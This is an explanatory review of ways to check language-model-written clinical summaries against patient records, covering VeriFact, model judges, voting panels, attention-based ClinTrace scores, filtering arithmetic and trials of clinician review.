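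When a model attaches quotations to its claims, a judge can check each claim against its quotation alone. *Verifiable by Construction* labels each of these claims fully supported, partially supported, not supported or contradicted. This check can catch a real quotation that doesn't support the claim beside it. But the support rate leaves out claims that have no quotation, so a model can score well by attaching quotations only to its easiest claims.

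### Checking against a whole chart

A hospital chart can be too long for a judge to read for every claim. VeriFact, the system that Chung and colleagues built, therefore searches the chart first:

1. A model splits the summary into claims and every note in the chart into facts.
2. For each claim, a search program finds the facts closest to it in meaning or wording. A ranking model keeps the best matches, up to 50.
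3. A model judge compares the claim with those facts, labels it Supported, Not Supported or Not Addressed, and gives a reason.
4. The system combines the labels into a score sheet for the summary.

VeriFact checked 30 claims in a sample summary about a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct, and labelled 27 Supported, two Not Supported and one Not Addressed. One of the flagged claims was that doctors had given him a breathing tube because his septic shock was getting worse. He did have septic shock and a breathing tube, but the notes showed that the tube was for a procedure. A check that looked only for matching terms would have passed the claim.

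The other Not Supported claim was that the man had a history of cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle. The judge's stated reason was that the retrieved facts didn't mention it. By VeriFact's definitions, the claim should have been labeled Not Addressed, and Chung and colleagues found that the system generally overused Not Supported. The judge was given only the retrieved facts, so the diagnosis could have been elsewhere in the chart.

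The number of retrieved facts mattered more than any other setting. In one of the best versions, agreement with clinicians on claims from model-written summaries rose from 70.9% with five facts per claim to 88.8% with 50. With only five, the supporting fact was probably often missing. Agreement was still rising at 50, the most the researchers' hardware could handle.

VeriFact's best agreement with clinicians on whole sentences was 92.7%. Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact checks text against a chart better than the average clinician, because clinicians agreed with one another on only 88.5% of claims and 84.7% of sentences. But those figures measure agreement between individual clinicians, whereas VeriFact's figures measure its agreement with the majority view of three clinicians.

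Clinicians agree with the majority label more often than with each other. If two clinicians choose one label and the third chooses another, only one of the three pairs agrees, but two of the three clinicians match the majority. The average clinician's agreement with the majority is therefore about halfway between the pairwise figure and 100%, or roughly 94% for claims and 92% for sentences. By this measure, VeriFact did worse than a typical clinician on claims and about as well on sentences. The measure favours the clinicians somewhat, since their own votes helped form the majority.

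VeriFact did less well on summaries written by doctors, which contained information missing from the available notes. Agreement on claims was only 79.2%, even when Not Supported and Not Addressed were treated as one label. Chung and colleagues warn that performance could also drop when a clinician edits a model's draft and adds undocumented information. The same Llama model wrote the other summaries, split them and judged them, so it could have repeated its own misreadings. VeriFact also doesn't check for omissions.

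### How reliable model judges are

Model judges are fast. *Artificial Authority*, a review of their use in healthcare, describes one that scored summaries of patient records in 22 seconds each, while physicians took about ten minutes. Its scores agreed well with the physicians' scores (intraclass correlation 0.818, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the scores covered nine qualities, including thoroughness and organisation, so the correlation doesn't show how many invented statements the judge caught.

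As with human reviewers, high overall agreement can hide disagreement about the few errors. *CliniCIRCA* (2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro with two psychiatric clinicians who had checked timelines of events from mental health records. Errors made up 3.96% of the events. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.986 for correct events and 0.669 for errors. If Gemini and the clinicians flagged the same number of events, each missed about a third of those the other flagged.

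A loose definition of agreement can hide errors too. *MedCaseAgent* (2026) compares a model judge's scores with those from 30 clinician assessments of reports on rare diseases, and counts two scores as agreeing if they are within two points. By that definition, the judge agreed with the clinicians on factual accuracy in 23 of the 30 assessments, on omissions in 26 and on citations in 24. The assessments covered only ten cases, so these counts are weak evidence of how the judge would do on other reports.

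Language models can check a summary for omissions if clinicians first list what it should contain. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, clinicians chose the key facts for each hospital stay, and several models voted on whether a summary included them. The models' majority vote agreed with that of seven physicians with a kappa of 0.81, compared with 0.67 for a single expert. This method looks for omissions, which VeriFact does not, but it would miss an invented dose because the models check only the facts on the list. Clinicians also have to write a new list for every case.

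Having several models vote can also help filter out ungrounded claims. *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* used a panel of five models to check claims about cancer research. As the number of models required to accept a claim rose, the share of hallucinated claims that were accepted fell, and agreement with human experts was highest when at least four had to accept. But a stricter rule can also reject more sound claims, and extra models help little if they all make the same mistake.

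### Using the model's attention

Most of these checks require another round of processing by a model. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Abstention*, tested a signal that needs less computation because it is already available when a model writes a summary. A model writes one token at a time, and for each token it computes attention weights, which control how strongly it draws on each part of the text so far. If the weights are concentrated on one sentence of the source document, the new text may well come from that sentence, but if they are spread thinly, the model may be adding something that is not in the source.

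The method, called ClinTrace, averages the weights across the whole network and adds them up for each source sentence. The score for a token is the largest of these sums:

token score = highest total attention on any one source sentence

A summary sentence's score is usually the average of its token scores. The same calculation can link the sentence to the source sentences that received the most attention.

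In one example, a patient reported weight gain and infertility, and the doctor diagnosed acanthosis nigricans, which causes dark patches of skin. The general-purpose model Qwen3-8B wrote a four-sentence summary. The first sentence, about the weight gain and infertility, was grounded and scored 0.027. The last sentence scored lowest, at 0.016. It linked the skin condition to polycystic ovary syndrome as a possible cause of the infertility. Neither the doctor nor the patient had mentioned the syndrome, and a clinician who believed the summary might have ordered unnecessary hormone tests.

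Yan and colleagues tested the scores on summaries of radiology reports and of conversations between doctors and patients. They used AUROC, here the probability that a randomly chosen supported sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen faulty one, so guessing gives 0.5. ClinTrace reached 0.767 for HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, a model trained on medical data, but only 0.586 for Qwen3-8B. A simpler method, comparing each summary sentence with the source sentence closest in meaning, did about as well for HuatuoGPT (0.764) and better for Qwen3 (0.697). Yan and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to medical training, but they tested only one model of each kind.

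Withholding the lowest-scoring 20% of HuatuoGPT's sentences raised the share of supported sentences among those left from 61.7% to 72.6%. In a set of 3,000 sentences, this would mean withholding 600, about 490 of them unsupported. About 660 of the 1,150 unsupported sentences would remain, which is too many for a doctor to trust every sentence that isn't withheld.

Claude Opus 4.6 judged which sentences were faulty, and Yan and colleagues checked only 100 of its judgements by hand. Some of the faults were trivial. In both printed radiology examples, it marked the heading "IMPRESSION:" as unsupported. In both dialogue examples, the scores fell with each successive sentence, so a low score may partly reflect a sentence's position in the summary.

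Attention is also a poor guide to contradictions. A model that writes "once a week" may be drawing heavily on the sentence about weighing yourself every day. In one radiology example, fluid had decreased on the right side of the chest and was unchanged on the left. The summary sentence that combined the two as "stable or decreased" scored 0.022, the same as a fully supported sentence in that summary.

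### What a filter leaves behind

A check's usefulness depends partly on how many of the answers are ungrounded. Suppose a model writes 1,000 question–answer pairs, of which 80 are ungrounded. A checker catches 80% of the ungrounded pairs and wrongly flags 10% of the others, so it flags 64 ungrounded pairs and 92 grounded ones. If the developer discards all 156, 16 of the remaining 844 pairs are ungrounded. The check has cut the share of ungrounded pairs from 8% to 1.9%, but only 41% of the discarded pairs were ungrounded.

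In general, if a share e of the pairs is ungrounded, and the checker catches a share c of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then

ungrounded share of what remains = e(1 − c) / [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − f)]

share of flags that are right = ec / [ec + (1 − e)f]

The table compares this example with two others. One uses GPT-4o's measured rates from *FACTEHR*, assuming they hold for these pairs. The other applies the made-up checker to output from a better model, with only 10 ungrounded pairs per 1,000.

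| | Made-up checker | GPT-4o's rates | Made-up checker, better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ungrounded pairs at the start | 80 | 80 | 10 |
| Ungrounded pairs flagged | 64 | 52 | 8 |
| Good pairs flagged | 92 | 36 | 99 |
| Pairs remaining | 844 | 912 | 893 |
| Ungrounded pairs remaining | 16 (1.9%) | 28 (3.1%) | 2 (0.2%) |
| Flags that are right | 41% | 59% | 7% |

At GPT-4o's rates, the checker misses more ungrounded pairs but discards far fewer good ones. With the better model, more than nine in ten of the same checker's flags are wrong. A developer making training data may not mind, because 99 good pairs are easy to replace. A clinician who keeps getting false alarms may start ignoring alarms.

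Adding a second checker helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose the developer runs a second checker with the same accuracy on the 844 remaining pairs. If its errors are independent of the first checker's, about 3 ungrounded pairs will be left among 748, or 0.4%. If it misses all the same ungrounded pairs but wrongly flags another 10% of the grounded ones, the dataset shrinks to 761 pairs and still has all 16 ungrounded ones, so the error rate rises from 1.9% to 2.1%.

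*Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) describes a system that adds a fact-checking step to summaries of real patient records from MIMIC. After this check, two clinicians found 97 of 104 summaries accurate. The other seven mostly involved rare illnesses or the order of events over long periods. The 95% interval for the share of inaccurate summaries is about 3% to 13%. This result doesn't show how many summaries would have been accurate without the check.

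### What clinicians catch and miss

Hospitals usually rely on a clinician to read a model's draft before signing it. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a trial that measured what clinicians catch in this review. The original study is an October 2026 preprint on medRxiv. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children leaving a paediatric emergency department to receive either standard template-based discharge papers or papers drafted by an open model running on the hospital's own computers. The analysis covers 117 of them, 58 with model-drafted papers and 59 with standard ones.

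Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They removed 18 of 22 unsupported additions (82%) but caught only 6 of 22 wrongly expanded abbreviations (27%), so 20 of these 44 faults remained after review. The 95% intervals are wide, roughly 62% to 93% for additions and 13% to 48% for abbreviations, but they don't overlap.

A doctor may notice an added detail because they don't remember it from the visit, but a wrongly expanded abbreviation can be harder to spot because it looks like a harmless translation. "MS", for example, can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve) or morphine sulphate, and any of these can look natural in a sentence. A model judge might also miss the error if it expands the abbreviation the same way.

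The 82% may overstate how well doctors detect additions, since a doctor could delete a sentence to save space without noticing that it was unsupported. In the ACI-Bench review, the first human pass found at most 43% of the sentences that a clinician eventually confirmed were unsupported, although those reviewers hadn't treated the patients.

None of the faults in the trial's final records for physicians was rated seriously consequential, but with only 58 model-drafted cases, the true rate of such faults could still be as high as about 5%. Families in both groups understood their papers about equally well.

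Editing can also remove good content. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, Song, Park and colleagues studied six emergency physicians at a large South Korean hospital. JUCM, an urgent care journal, reports that the physicians wrote 300 notes by hand and produced another 300 by editing a model's drafts, all from the same 50 cases. The edited notes scored higher than the handwritten ones for correctness (4.38 against 4.20 out of 5) and completeness (4.23 against 4.03), but the unedited drafts were more complete than either, at 4.34. The number of edits therefore doesn't show whether a review improved a note.

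In the filtering example, a clinician who read all 844 remaining pairs and caught 82% of the ungrounded ones would miss about 3 of the 16. If the faults were as hard to spot as the abbreviations, the clinician would miss about 12. A clinician who read only the 156 flagged pairs could restore most of the 92 good ones but would never see the 16 ungrounded pairs that passed the filter.

### Whether links to the source help

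Checking text against a whole chart is slow. The clinicians who worked with Chung and colleagues spent about 2.4 minutes on each label, even though they could search the notes by keyword. At that rate, one clinician would need over an hour to check the 28 claims in a typical model-written summary, and few doctors have that much time for a document meant to save them work.

A link to the right passage should cut out much of the searching, and Yan and colleagues suggest that ClinTrace's links could do this. The links scored 88% to 97% on F1 when Claude Opus 4.6 judged which source sentences supported each summary sentence. When the models had to cite their own sources, they scored only 29% to 42%. But these figures measure how well the links match another model's choices, not whether doctors find more errors or finish sooner. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that a trial with clinicians would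 be needed to show whether the method improves trust and patient safety.

These links can falsely reassure readers, as can the citations that models write themselves. ClinTrace links every token to the source sentence that received the most attention, even if that sentence doesn't support it, so an invented statement can come with a link to a real passage. Links from a summary to the record also don't show what the summary left out.
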